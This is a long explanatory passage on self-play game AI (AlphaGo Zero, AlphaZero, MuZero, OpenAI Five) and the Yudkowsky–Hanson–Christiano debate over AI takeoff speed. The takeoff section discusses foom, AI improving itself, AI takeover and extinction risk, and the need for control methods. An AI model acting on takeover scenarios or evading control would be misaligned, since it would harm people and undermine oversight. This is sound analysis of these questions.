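The search's move probabilities, π, are usually better than the network's initial estimates, p, because the search has checked those estimates against the opponent's possible replies. The program can therefore train the network to bring p closer to π, without an expert to learn from.

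In a self-play game, the program searches at every turn and plays a move according to π until the game ends. The rules then decide the result z, which is +1 for positions where the eventual winner was to move and −1 for the others. Every position becomes a training example with two targets, and training changes the weights to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error of the value. In the second, π·log p is the sum over all moves of π times the logarithm of p, and the minus sign makes the term smallest when p equals π. In the third, θ is the network's weights and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, so the term discourages large weights, which helps prevent overfitting. The constant c, unrelated to the c in the selection rule, was 0.0001.

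### One position, worked through

Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network estimates the position's value at 0.1 and gives move A the highest probability. The program then runs 100 simulations and finds a good reply to A for the opponent.

| Move | Network's p | Average result Q | Visits | Search's π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.15 | 20 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.40 | 70 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.35 | 10 | 0.1 |

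The visit counts follow from the selection rule. If its constant is 1, the bonuses are 0.29, 0.04 and 0.09. Each move's sum is then about 0.44, so none is clearly the next to try.

Suppose the program wins, so that z = +1. The value term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The policy term is −(0.2 × ln 0.6 + 0.7 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 1.18, and the loss, without the penalty on weights, is 1.99. Training changes the network's raw score for each move in proportion to π − p, which is −0.4 for A, +0.4 for B and 0 for C. It also moves v towards 1. After some training the network might return probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 and a value of 0.3, which would reduce the loss to 0.49 + 0.90 = 1.39. The next search from this position would start with B and could use its simulations to look for a better move.

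If the program had lost, v would fall but p would still move towards B. AlphaGo's reinforcement learning stage treated every move in a lost game as bad, but AlphaGo Zero has a separate target for each position, so it can learn a good move from a game it lost.

The rules limit how much a program that learns from its own games can reinforce its mistakes, because they determine the result of every finished game. At the start, when p and v are random, the search gets reliable information only near the end of a game, where its simulations reach finished positions. Once the network learns to judge these late positions, searches from slightly earlier ones can use its evaluations, and its judgement gradually becomes accurate for positions closer to the opening.

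The team mixed 25% random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each search. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program chose moves in proportion to how often the search had visited them, so that the games would vary. A new version replaced the old one in self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it. An equally strong version would do this by luck about 2% of the time.

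Earlier research had suggested that a program learning through self-play might cycle between strategies without improving, or forget what it had learned. Myungwan Kim had expected AlphaGo to stop improving if it played mostly against itself. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly throughout training.

### Three days and forty days

The first run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. After three hours, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, it had some grasp of territory and of which groups would live. It learned ladders, one of the first things people are taught, much later. After 36 hours, it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, which had taken months to train. After 72 hours, it played that version with two hours per player, as in Seoul, and won 100–0.

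For the second run, the team doubled the depth of the network and trained it for about 40 days and 29 million games. It then beat Master, the version of AlphaGo from early 2017, by 89 games to 11. The ratings below come from a separate tournament played at five seconds a move. Tensor processing units (TPUs) are chips that Google designed for neural networks.

| Program | Hardware for play | Elo |
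|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | not given | 3,055 |

Search accounts for 2,130 of the finished program's 5,185 Elo points. Without search, the network's first choices still earn a rating slightly above the 2,908 that Fan Hui had in DeepMind's earlier tournament. The team included matches against humans in the calculation because ratings based only on games between AlphaGo versions were unrealistically high. Those matches are few, so 5,185 is a better guide to the program's strength against other programs than to the handicap a professional would need against it.

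AlphaGo Zero played on one machine, but training it took far more. The team used 64 GPUs to adjust the weights and did not say how many machines played the training games. Each search took about 0.4 seconds. At 200 moves a game, 4.9 million games contain 980 million searches, or about 12 years of computing, so finishing in three days meant running roughly 1,500 searches at once. The three-day figure later became evidence in the dispute over takeoff speed, and forecasters added estimates of the training compute to their trend lines.

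### Better at predicting people, worse at Go

To test the value of human games, the team trained a second network of the same design on games from KGS. On professional games, this network's first choice matched the player's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training.

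According to the paper's text, the human-trained network was also better at predicting who won professional games, but the paper's tables show the reverse. The human-trained network's average squared error was 0.207, against 0.177 for AlphaGo Zero.

According to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), Satinder Singh, a computer scientist who wrote an accompanying article in *Nature*, saw the results as a sign that reinforcement learning can far outperform systems that rely on human expertise. The results are good evidence that human games are unnecessary in Go, but weaker evidence that using them does harm. The human-trained network learned from a fixed collection of games, while AlphaGo Zero kept producing new games of rising quality. Master started from human games and then improved by self-play, but it also kept the rollouts and the hand-designed input, so its defeat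 cannot be attributed to the human games alone.

Network design also matters. The team trained four networks on the same self-play games to compare designs. Some used residual blocks, which add each block's input to its output and so make deep networks easier to train. Replacing the older type of layer with these blocks raised AlphaGo's Elo rating by more than 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Elo gains from separate changes don't necessarily add up exactly, but a better network could account for most of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Zero and the version that beat Lee.

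### AlphaZero and the Stockfish matches

In December 2017 DeepMind extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) named the program AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It predicts an expected result, since chess games can be drawn, and does not use the board's symmetries, which AlphaGo Zero had used to turn each training position into eight. It has no 55% test because it updates a single network continuously. The team trained a separate copy for each game but kept almost all the settings the same.

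Chess seemed less suited than Go to AlphaZero's method. Its network was built from small local filters, which suit chess less well because a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Chess programs based on Monte Carlo tree search had also been much weaker than those based on alpha–beta search. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, against 60 million for Stockfish, the open-source program that had won the 2016 computer chess championship. The team suggested that AlphaZero succeeded despite these disadvantages because Monte Carlo search averages many evaluations, so their errors tend to cancel out. Alpha–beta plays towards the best score it can force, so one badly wrong evaluation can decide the move.

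AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, a result that made headlines. During those hours, 5,000 TPUs were playing games. The four-TPU machine that AlphaZero used in its match against Stockfish would have needed about seven months to play as many.

Doggers reported in *AlphaZero Chess* that the news of AlphaZero's win over Stockfish had shocked the chess world. Larry Kaufman, the chess consultant on a rival program, Komodo, was less surprised. He told chess.com in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* that he had been "rather expecting something like this" since AlphaGo Zero. He added that AlphaZero had in effect built its own opening book through self-play, so the match would have been fairer if Stockfish had had one too.

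Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, gave chess.com a longer list of objections, which Pineta reposted in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. He said the fixed minute per move made Stockfish's time management useless, although its developers had put great effort into having it spend longer on critical moves. He added that the version was a year old and ran with far more search threads than anyone had properly tested. A year later, chess24 recalled that others had complained that Stockfish had too little memory for storing positions it had already examined.

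The full paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), appeared in *Science* and reported a new match. The percentages and Elo leads below are calculated from the results.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game plus 15 seconds a move |
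| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads, 1 GB of position memory | 44 processor cores, as in the championship |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Elo lead this implies | 100 | 52 |

The objections were partly justified, since AlphaZero's lead was about half as large in the second match. The longer games may explain some of the drop, because more thinking time tends to produce more draws. But AlphaZero still won 155 games and lost 6, so it was clearly the stronger program. It also won every match against a newer version of Stockfish, against a version with a strong opening book, and from the championship's opening positions.

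The hardware still differed, because AlphaZero was built for TPUs, which Stockfish cannot use. The best answer to this objection is that AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time. DeepMind ran every match itself, although it published 210 of the chess games. KataGo has since provided outside evidence that the training method works, at least in Go.

In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. In Go, it won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, and *Learning to Play* concludes that AlphaZero is slightly stronger. That conclusion applies only to the version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for three days, because the AlphaZero paper reports no match against the one that trained for 40 days.

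### MuZero: learning the rules as well

AlphaZero's search relies on the exact rules of the game to work out the position after each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which uses a learned model instead. MuZero turns the current board or screen into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. For each move the search considers, the model produces the next hidden state and predicts the reward, the value and the move probabilities there. Training adjusts the model to bring these predictions closer to the rewards, results and search probabilities from real play.

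MuZero's hidden state only has to contain the information needed for its predictions. It doesn't have to resemble a board, and it can leave out details of an Atari screen that don't affect the score. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman level at the three board games and set a new record on Atari, where earlier planning programs had done badly because they had no accurate model of the games. The Atari agent EfficientZero is a later version of MuZero.

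MuZero worked "without the rules" only in its search. It still learned from millions of real games, and a program with the rules built in had to run them, rule out illegal moves and report the winner.

### When self-play works

Silver and colleagues wrote that their approach applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players can see the full state of the game.

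The simulator has to be fast as well as accurate. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, or about 1.6 trillion over its three-day training run. A learned model can replace the simulator, but only if the program can collect enough real experience to train it, and few activities outside games and software allow a program to make that many mistakes.

The result also has to be unambiguous, because z is the only information that comes from outside the loop. Even in Go, human scoring assumes that players stop once the boundaries are settled. A beginner program can't recognize that point, so the team trained with a scoring rule that gives a result for any final position.

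Self-play gives the network an equal opponent at every level of strength, which keeps the odds near even and the results informative. If one side wins 99% of the games, the network almost always predicts the outcome z correctly already and learns little from it. A task without an opponent needs another source of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard.

DeepMind's evidence covers three games, though Hassabis writes that AlphaZero taught itself to master "any 2-player perfect information game". He also calls AlphaProof, a later DeepMind system for proving mathematical statements, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. Formal mathematics is a natural next step, because a computer can check a proof as reliably as it can score a game of Go.

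### How much was built in?

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, objected to DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero had started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he treats a mind's abilities as a product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience, but AlphaGo Zero began with the rules, the layout of the board, its symmetries, a convolutional network and tree search.

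The Atari program DQN had less built in, with no rules and no search. Marcus suspected, without evidence, that DeepMind had tried DQN on Go and not reported the failure. He concluded that AlphaGo Zero shows "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with", and that other problems would need other built-in parts. The negotiating game Diplomacy, for example, would need an understanding of other people's intentions.

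The AlphaGo Zero paper lists the rules, the scoring, the grid and the symmetries as knowledge the program was given, so the disagreement is over which of these mattered. AlphaZero did not use the symmetries and still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, and MuZero's search did not use the rules. Marcus had expected DeepMind to need a broader set of built-in parts to cover both board games and Atari, but MuZero handled both with one algorithm. That algorithm added a learned model but assumed less about the game than AlphaZero did.

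He was right about transfer. Each copy of AlphaZero could play only the game it had trained on, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) conceded in *AlphaZero* that such systems often fail when a task changes even slightly. He was also right about tree search, which AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both still used. In AlphaGo Zero, the search produced the move targets that the network trained on, and without search the finished program was weaker than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui.

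## Takeoff speed: did AlphaGo Zero show that AI can improve abruptly?

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated it with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected that one project could find a fairly simple design for a general AI, which would then improve itself and could pull far ahead of the rest of the world within a few years at most, and perhaps within hours. The two men called this "foom". Hanson expected AI to develop over decades, as industry had, through a great many parts that different firms invent, sell and combine, with no single project getting far ahead.

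Whether AI improves gradually or abruptly affects how people should prepare. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), a gradual takeoff would let researchers test systems slightly below human ability and give governments time to react. In a sudden one, researchers would need to have control methods ready beforehand, with no chance to test them.

### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero

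In October 2017, the month the AlphaGo Zero paper came out, Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the program was evidence for his side.

Hanson had relied partly on knowledge that takes a long time to accumulate. Go players had built up their knowledge over centuries, and DeepMind's program became stronger after the team discarded all of it. Yudkowsky took this as support for his earlier claim that "our accumulated skills are crap". The result supports that claim only for fields that suit self-play as well as Go does.

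AlphaGo Zero was also simpler than its predecessor. It needed a few general components to play Go, whereas Yudkowsky understood Hanson to expect that adapting AI to any field would take many specialised components from many companies.

One laboratory, DeepMind, combined those components. Yudkowsky thought that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was Google's TPUs, DeepMind's expertise, or both. But DeepMind's lead did not last, because it published the method and others, including the developer of KataGo, used it. In a foom, the leading project would have to keep its advantage long enough to build on it.

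Finally, Yudkowsky stressed the speed. He said that in two years Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind no longer bothered with human opponents. About two years did pass between Fan Hui's defeat and AlphaGo Zero, but his starting point is less fair to the earlier programs, which had already reached 5 or 6 dan amateur between 2012 and 2014.

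Yudkowsky's 2008 case for abrupt improvement had rested mostly on AI improving itself, but AlphaGo Zero's gains came from researchers improving and simplifying its design. He concluded that AI can improve at a pace that looks like foom before it improves itself. He wrote that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against it, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

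Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system, which a program can learn by playing itself. He replied that humans had the same closed system and took centuries to learn it. Hanson could still argue that the wider world contains facts that are slow to learn however fast an AI thinks. Yudkowsky wanted that assumption written down and checked against new evidence, because he believed the world would end if people relied on it and it was false.

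### Hanson's replies

Hanson had answered a similar claim in 2016, after Yudkowsky wrote that progress in Go confirmed his own predictions. Hanson wrote that a small team can sometimes make one product much better with one secret innovation, but a nation's economy grows steadily because it adds up the work of many teams. In his view, an AI with near-human ability at almost every economically important mental task would have the scope of a nation. A Go program has the scope of an ordinary software product, so a big jump in Go was not clearly unusual.

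In 2017 Hanson added an argument about complexity. Computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman results, such as sorting and linear regression, yet programmers still solve most problems with complicated combinations of them. Hanson saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. He had never claimed that people had found them all, so the discovery of another did little to change his view. He thought simple tools would never be enough by themselves, so discovering the last one would not let its owner overtake everyone else.

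One reader objected that earlier Go programs had also been complicated combinations of tools, and that AlphaGo Zero had replaced such a combination with a single tool. This is a good objection, because it means AlphaGo Zero is some evidence that complexity can disappear as methods improve, although Go is one narrow field.

Both men were asking for evidence that did not yet exist. Hanson said in 2016 that a formal dataset of software projects could change his mind if it showed that small teams had made unusually large, general jumps with some class of AI programs. In 2017 he said the best evidence about the need for complexity would be the complexity of systems that are both capable and broad. The human brain is arguably the only such system, and he expected artificial ones to provide more evidence when they arrived. A reader who leaned towards Hanson said he would lean the other way if there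 were a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, or a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex.

In his 2017 post, Yudkowsky named no observation that would count against his view. In his 2021 discussions with Christiano, he accepted that a very large rise in world output before the arrival of AI powerful enough to end the world would count against it.

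### Christiano's calculation

By 2021 Christiano was the main defender of a gradual takeoff, though he put the chance of a fast one at about one in three. He predicted that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky kept citing AlphaGo as the kind of event that should surprise someone with this view, so Christiano worked out how surprising it was.

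He first measured progress in stones. Programs had gained about one stone a year between 1980 and 2015, and the best reached 4 or 5 dan in 2012. By his count, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was 4 or 5 stones stronger than those programs, and DeepMind's best later system was about 8 stones stronger than that AlphaGo. He concluded that Go was 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend. After subtracting about 3 stones for extra computing power, he suggested that it was six years ahead of schedule, or five after allowing for inflated ratings.

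Yudkowsky distrusted the unit. He asked what the chess graph would look like in pawn handicaps, and worried that someone had searched in hindsight for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. To him, going from 5 dan amateur to 9 dan professional in four years was an enormous leap. Christiano explained that by a stone he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph he was using dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. He then did the calculation again in Elo. At about 200 points a year, a gain of 3,200 points is

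3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress,

and it had taken about 5 years, which put Go 11 years ahead of schedule.

| Christiano's estimate | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|
| In stones, after discounts | 5–6 |
| In Elo, before discounts | 11 |
| In Elo, less at least 2 years for better hardware | 9 at most |
| Also allowing for inflated self-play ratings | 7–9 |
| Best guess, "all things considered" | 10 |

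He granted that 10 was "a lot bigger than 5". The last figure is odd because it is higher than what remains after the hardware discount alone. He didn't show how he got it, and said only that he had also understated how much of the gain came in reaching Lee Sedol's level.

Christiano called the program AlphaZero, but the ratings he cited are from the AlphaGo Zero paper. The 3,200 points nearly match the gap between AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 and Crazy Stone's 1,929. Crazy Stone was a 6-dan program, one or two ranks above the best of 2012, so if it was his baseline, using a 2012 program instead would add roughly one or two years to the lead.

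The conversion from stones to Elo matters more. At DeepMind's figure of 230 points per stone and a trend of one stone a year, the 3,200-point gain equals 14 years of progress and put Go 9 years ahead of its trend. At the 158 points per rank that DeepMind's own tournament suggests, the gain equals 20 years and the lead is 15. Go clearly ran ahead of its trend under both conversions, but the estimated lead could be off by more than five years.

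Yudkowsky's worry about units has since gained some support from the other direction. AlphaGo Zero's rating was about 1,700 Elo points above Lee's, or seven handicap stones at DeepMind's conversion rate. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo won two of three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. The conditions favoured Shin, and he is stronger than Lee was, but the result suggests that near the top level of play, a huge gap in Elo is much smaller in handicap stones.

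Christiano attributed the jump to how little anyone had invested in computer Go, which let DeepMind's much larger effort make years of ordinary progress at once. He expected such jumps to become rarer as a technology becomes valuable, because many well-funded teams then compete and take the easy gains as they appear. Yudkowsky did not think that the decisive AI system would come from such an industry. He compared that system to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the first that could fly at all, and to the atomic bomb. Christiano called the bomb the outer limit of what was plausible. He conceded that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI systems that improve AI behaved like AlphaZero.

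### How rare are jumps?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in the history of technology. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, as Christiano did. For example, if a record stood at 600 five years ago, normally rises by 2 a year and is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5 years, a jump of 95 years.

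The group examined 38 trends and found a jump of at least ten years in 20 of them. Ten events produced a jump of more than a century that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons produced a jump of about 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable produced a jump of about 2,000 years in the speed of sending a short message.

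These figures overstate how common jumps are, because the group chose trends it thought likely to contain them. Go was not among its cases. Christiano's estimates for AlphaGo Zero fall on both sides of the group's ten-year threshold, so whether it counts as a discontinuity depends on the discounts he applies. Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them look small in fast-moving fields, since ten years of progress in computer Go took programs from weak to strong amateur play.

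Among the AI cases, the group found no jump equal to ten years of earlier progress in image recognition when AlexNet, a neural network, won the main competition by a wide margin in 2012. This is weak evidence, because the group compared AlexNet with only two earlier years of results.

Chess has a much longer record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from a Swedish association that tests programs against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts found no jump worth ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018. The largest, in 2008, was worth four years, and part of it came from the association's switch to faster computers at the same time. Elsewhere the group puts the same jump at a bit over five years, so even with clean data the size depends on how one draws the trend.

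The chess record supports Christiano's explanation. Programmers had worked on chess for decades, and AlphaZero led Stockfish by no more than about 100 Elo points. AlphaGo Zero led Crazy Stone by more than 3,200. Part of the contrast comes from the many draws in top-level chess, which keep rating gaps small. Yudkowsky also noted that in chess DeepMind had aimed for a simpler and more general program rather than the strongest possible one.

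AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers whether AlphaZero is a reason to expect abrupt progress toward AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human ability across most tasks). The group had heard that AlphaZero was a jump in the ability to play several games with one system, but had not investigated. Even if this was true, the group did not think one case among many was a reason to expect jumps elsewhere. It would take the possibility more seriously if recent AI progress included a jump of at least ten years in a measure that people had already worked to improve. Go nearly meets this test. People had worked on it for decades, though in small teams, and Christiano's best guess put the jump at about ten years.

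### EfficientZero as a second case

In November 2021 Yudkowsky cited the Atari agent EfficientZero as a new example. He thought it was "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view if the reports were true, because DeepMind had put substantial effort into the same line of research.

MuZero trains its learned model only on rewards, values and move probabilities, a few numbers per step. EfficientZero also compares the hidden state it predicted with the one it computes from the next real screen. That gives it at least several hundred numbers to learn from, so it needs far less gameplay.

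Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that its scores were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky thought a better measure was how much more experience the earlier program would need to catch up, and Christiano agreed. One outside estimate for the most efficient version of MuZero was about four times as much, but Christiano suspected the true figure was higher.

He was still not very surprised. MuZero had never held the record for learning from so little play. A small academic group had set it in 2020 with an agent that learned to predict its own hidden states but did not use tree search, and EfficientZero combined that kind of prediction with tree search. By his rough count, the field had improved fourfold one year, twofold the next and then fourfold again. He judged that progress was clearly faster than the earlier trend in only 8 of 27 games.

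A "big AI application" that came from a clever insight in a field with few competitors would seriously challenge Christiano's view, and so would EfficientZero turning out to be essential for useful robots. Yudkowsky answered that if a neglected corner of research could produce EfficientZero's leap in Atari, the last step before AGI might also come from a neglected corner. Christiano accepted that his view depended on this not happening. EfficientZero did little to settle the debate because they disagreed about whether Atari resembled the research that would lead to AGI.

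Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one forecast to disagree on. Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano at first gave it under 4%, and later about 8%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced that experimental models had reached a gold-medal score. Yudkowsky had thought this about two to four times as likely as Christiano had, so the result is modest evidence in his favour. It also comes from a field where answers are easier to check than in most work.

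### Scaling, and the argument over Go again

By late 2021 Yudkowsky thought that events had turned out even further from Hanson's view than he himself had argued they would. He was unpleasantly surprised by how simple the architecture of a system that generalises could be, and by how fast such systems improved with more computing power. He had once thought that such fast gains would require AI systems to improve themselves. Now he could imagine companies reaching human ability, or somewhat beyond it, by building larger systems.

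This is evidence against Hanson's claim that breadth requires a complicated assembly of parts. But it also moved Yudkowsky a little towards Christiano's view. He wrote that if ordinary scaling can produce systems around human level, it becomes more plausible that the world will spend some time with them before a foom.

The length of that period was disputed again in 2025, after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, reposted *The Problem*, an introduction to AI as an extinction threat. *The Problem* claimed that as soon as AI can do a task at all, or very soon afterwards, it "vastly outstrips" any human. A critic replied that this was false for chess, essay writing and programming, and true for Go only if doing the task "at all" meant beating a top professional.

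A defender of the document conceded that the wording was exaggerated. He estimated that Go programs went from playing reasonably well in 2009 to far surpassing humans in 2017, while the same change in chess took about 40 years from the mid-1960s. He proposed saying instead that once AI competes with professionals at a task, humans usually can't keep up for more than a handful of years. Another commenter added that by 2014 a Go program was a useful training partner even for people preparing to become professionals.

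How quickly Go programs seem to have improved depends on the starting point. They took eight years to go from 1 dan on KGS to AlphaGo Zero, but only 15 months to go from beating Fan Hui to winning 60 straight games against top players. Which interval is the better guide to takeoff speed depends on whether AI becomes dangerous, or useful for safety research, when it matches a competent worker or a leading expert.

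The critic cared about the difference because people could study human-level systems and use them for research on controlling stronger ones. He thought having such systems for three years would cut the chance of an AI takeover to about a third. Some of the document's defenders doubted that anyone would use the time well enough for it to matter.

### Measuring the feedback loop

Games cannot show whether AI will speed up AI research, and that was the centre of Yudkowsky's original case. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure this. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of computers stopped growing. In their model this happens if

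return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1.

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research inputs grow. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the estimated return is 1. The last factor is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score on many AI tests. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so the factor is 6.5. The condition becomes 6.5 × (effect of AI on research effort) > 1, which means each additional point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15%.

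To estimate the real effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude, or about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen about ninefold. The researchers conclude that the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself but appears to be strengthening.

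The conclusion depends on the inputs. They also cite an estimate that algorithms now improve tenfold a year. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9% they estimate. But they consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and research inputs have probably more than tripled. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding with AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

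A second uncertainty is whether AI can improve every part of the research. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by just under half, and further gains in that process hardly reduce it. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in spurts, speeding up and then stalling on whatever AI cannot yet improve. This makes Hanson's argument about complexity measurable, because a system with many necessary parts is limited by the ones that improve slowest.

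Yudkowsky's 2017 argument could still hold if the measurement is low, since he had concluded from Go that fast gains don't require self-improvement. The model also allows for acceleration in only some fields. AI that gets rapidly better at optimising algorithms could speed up its own development without getting rapidly better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it in tasks where results are easy to check, including software, mathematics and games.

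## OpenAI Five and AlphaStar: self-play in complex video games

AlphaZero's method relies on both players seeing the whole board and on rules that give the exact position after any move. Dota 2 and StarCraft II provide neither. In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and each player controls one character, called a hero. In StarCraft II, two players each build an economy and can command hundreds of units. In both games, players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so they have to guess what the opponent is doing elsewhere.

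The games also involve many more decisions than Go. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second for about 45 minutes, so a program that acts on every fourth frame makes about 20,000 decisions, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. According to OpenAI (2018), simulating one frame of Dota 2 takes milliseconds, while simulating a move in Go takes nanoseconds. Even at one millisecond a frame, one rollout of a full game would take about 80 seconds. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar therefore played without tree search.

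Expert AI play in StarCraft II seemed far off in 2017, when DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher, released software for training agents on it. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) reported in the paper *StarCraft II* that standard deep reinforcement learning agents reached about novice level on small practice tasks.

### How OpenAI Five learned

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that receives about 16,000 numbers at each step instead of a picture of the screen. The numbers give the health, position and equipment of everything its team can see. The program then picks an action, such as moving or casting a spell, and a target. In the games against the world champions, a hero had on average between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero.

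OpenAI Five's network has 159 million weights, most of them in a long short-term memory (LSTM), a layer that passes a list of numbers from each step to the next, so the network can take account of an enemy that has moved out of sight. Five copies of the network, with identical weights, controlled the five heroes. Hand-written rules determined which items to buy, which abilities to upgrade and where to send the courier that delivers equipment.

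OpenAI trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method its researchers had published in 2017. AlphaGo's reinforcement learning stage made every move in a won game more likely. PPO instead uses each action's advantage, A, an estimate of how much better things went after the action than the value function had predicted. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. One large change based on a small sample can ruin a policy, and the ruined policy then collects the next batch of experience. PPO limits the change by maximising the average of

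min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where r is the action's new probability divided by the probability it had when the agent played it. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε was 0.2 for OpenAI Five.

Suppose an action had a probability of 0.10 and an advantage of +2. Raising the probability to 0.12 raises the objective from 2 to 2.4. Raising it further gains nothing, so this sample no longer pushes the probability up. If the advantage was −2, lowering the probability below 0.08 gains nothing. But if other updates have mistakenly raised the bad action's probability to 0.15, the minimum is the unclipped −3, and training can still lower it.

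PPO needs recent games because an advantage measures how good an action was under the policy that played it. In small-scale tests, using each piece of experience two or three times halved the speed of learning, and using data from about eight network versions earlier also slowed it badly. OpenAI Five used each step about once, while DQN could reuse a million stored steps. This helps explain why OpenAI Five needed so much play.

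### Rewards, teamwork and surgery

With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent plans about 100 steps ahead, or 13 seconds of Dota 2. OpenAI raised the factor during training until the agent planned 14 minutes ahead, or about 6,300 steps.

If the program had learned only from the final result, it would have had a single number with which to judge 20,000 decisions. The researchers therefore used shaped rewards, which are extra rewards for things that good players try to do. Each hero received 5 for a win, lost 1 for dying, and received 0.006 for each unit of gold it gained. The opposing team's average reward was then subtracted from each hero's reward, so that the two teams could not both gain by cooperating.

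A setting called team spirit, τ, determined how much the heroes shared:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × team average.

If one hero earns a reward of 2 and its four teammates earn nothing, the average is 0.4. With τ = 0.3, the hero receives 1.52 and each teammate 0.12. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.4. Full sharing matches the real goal, but a beginner is then rewarded for its teammates' actions and learns slowly which of its own actions helped. OpenAI started τ at 0.3 and raised it to 1.

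The program played 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. The team also randomised the heroes' starting strength, because an early one-against-one bot trained in 2017 had beaten other bots but played poorly against people.

Dota 2's developer changes the rules every few weeks, and OpenAI kept adding features to the program. Retraining from scratch after each change would have been too expensive, so the team transferred the trained weights into a new network, a procedure they called surgery. To add an input, for example, they connected it with weights of zero, so the network's choices stayed exactly the same at first. Training then moved those weights away from zero if the input was useful. The team performed more than twenty surgeries in ten months. They upgraded to one new version of the game eight days before the match with the champions.

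### From losing in Vancouver to beating the champions

The table gives the program's major matches against strong human teams, from the list in Berner and colleagues' paper.

| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost |
|---|---|---|
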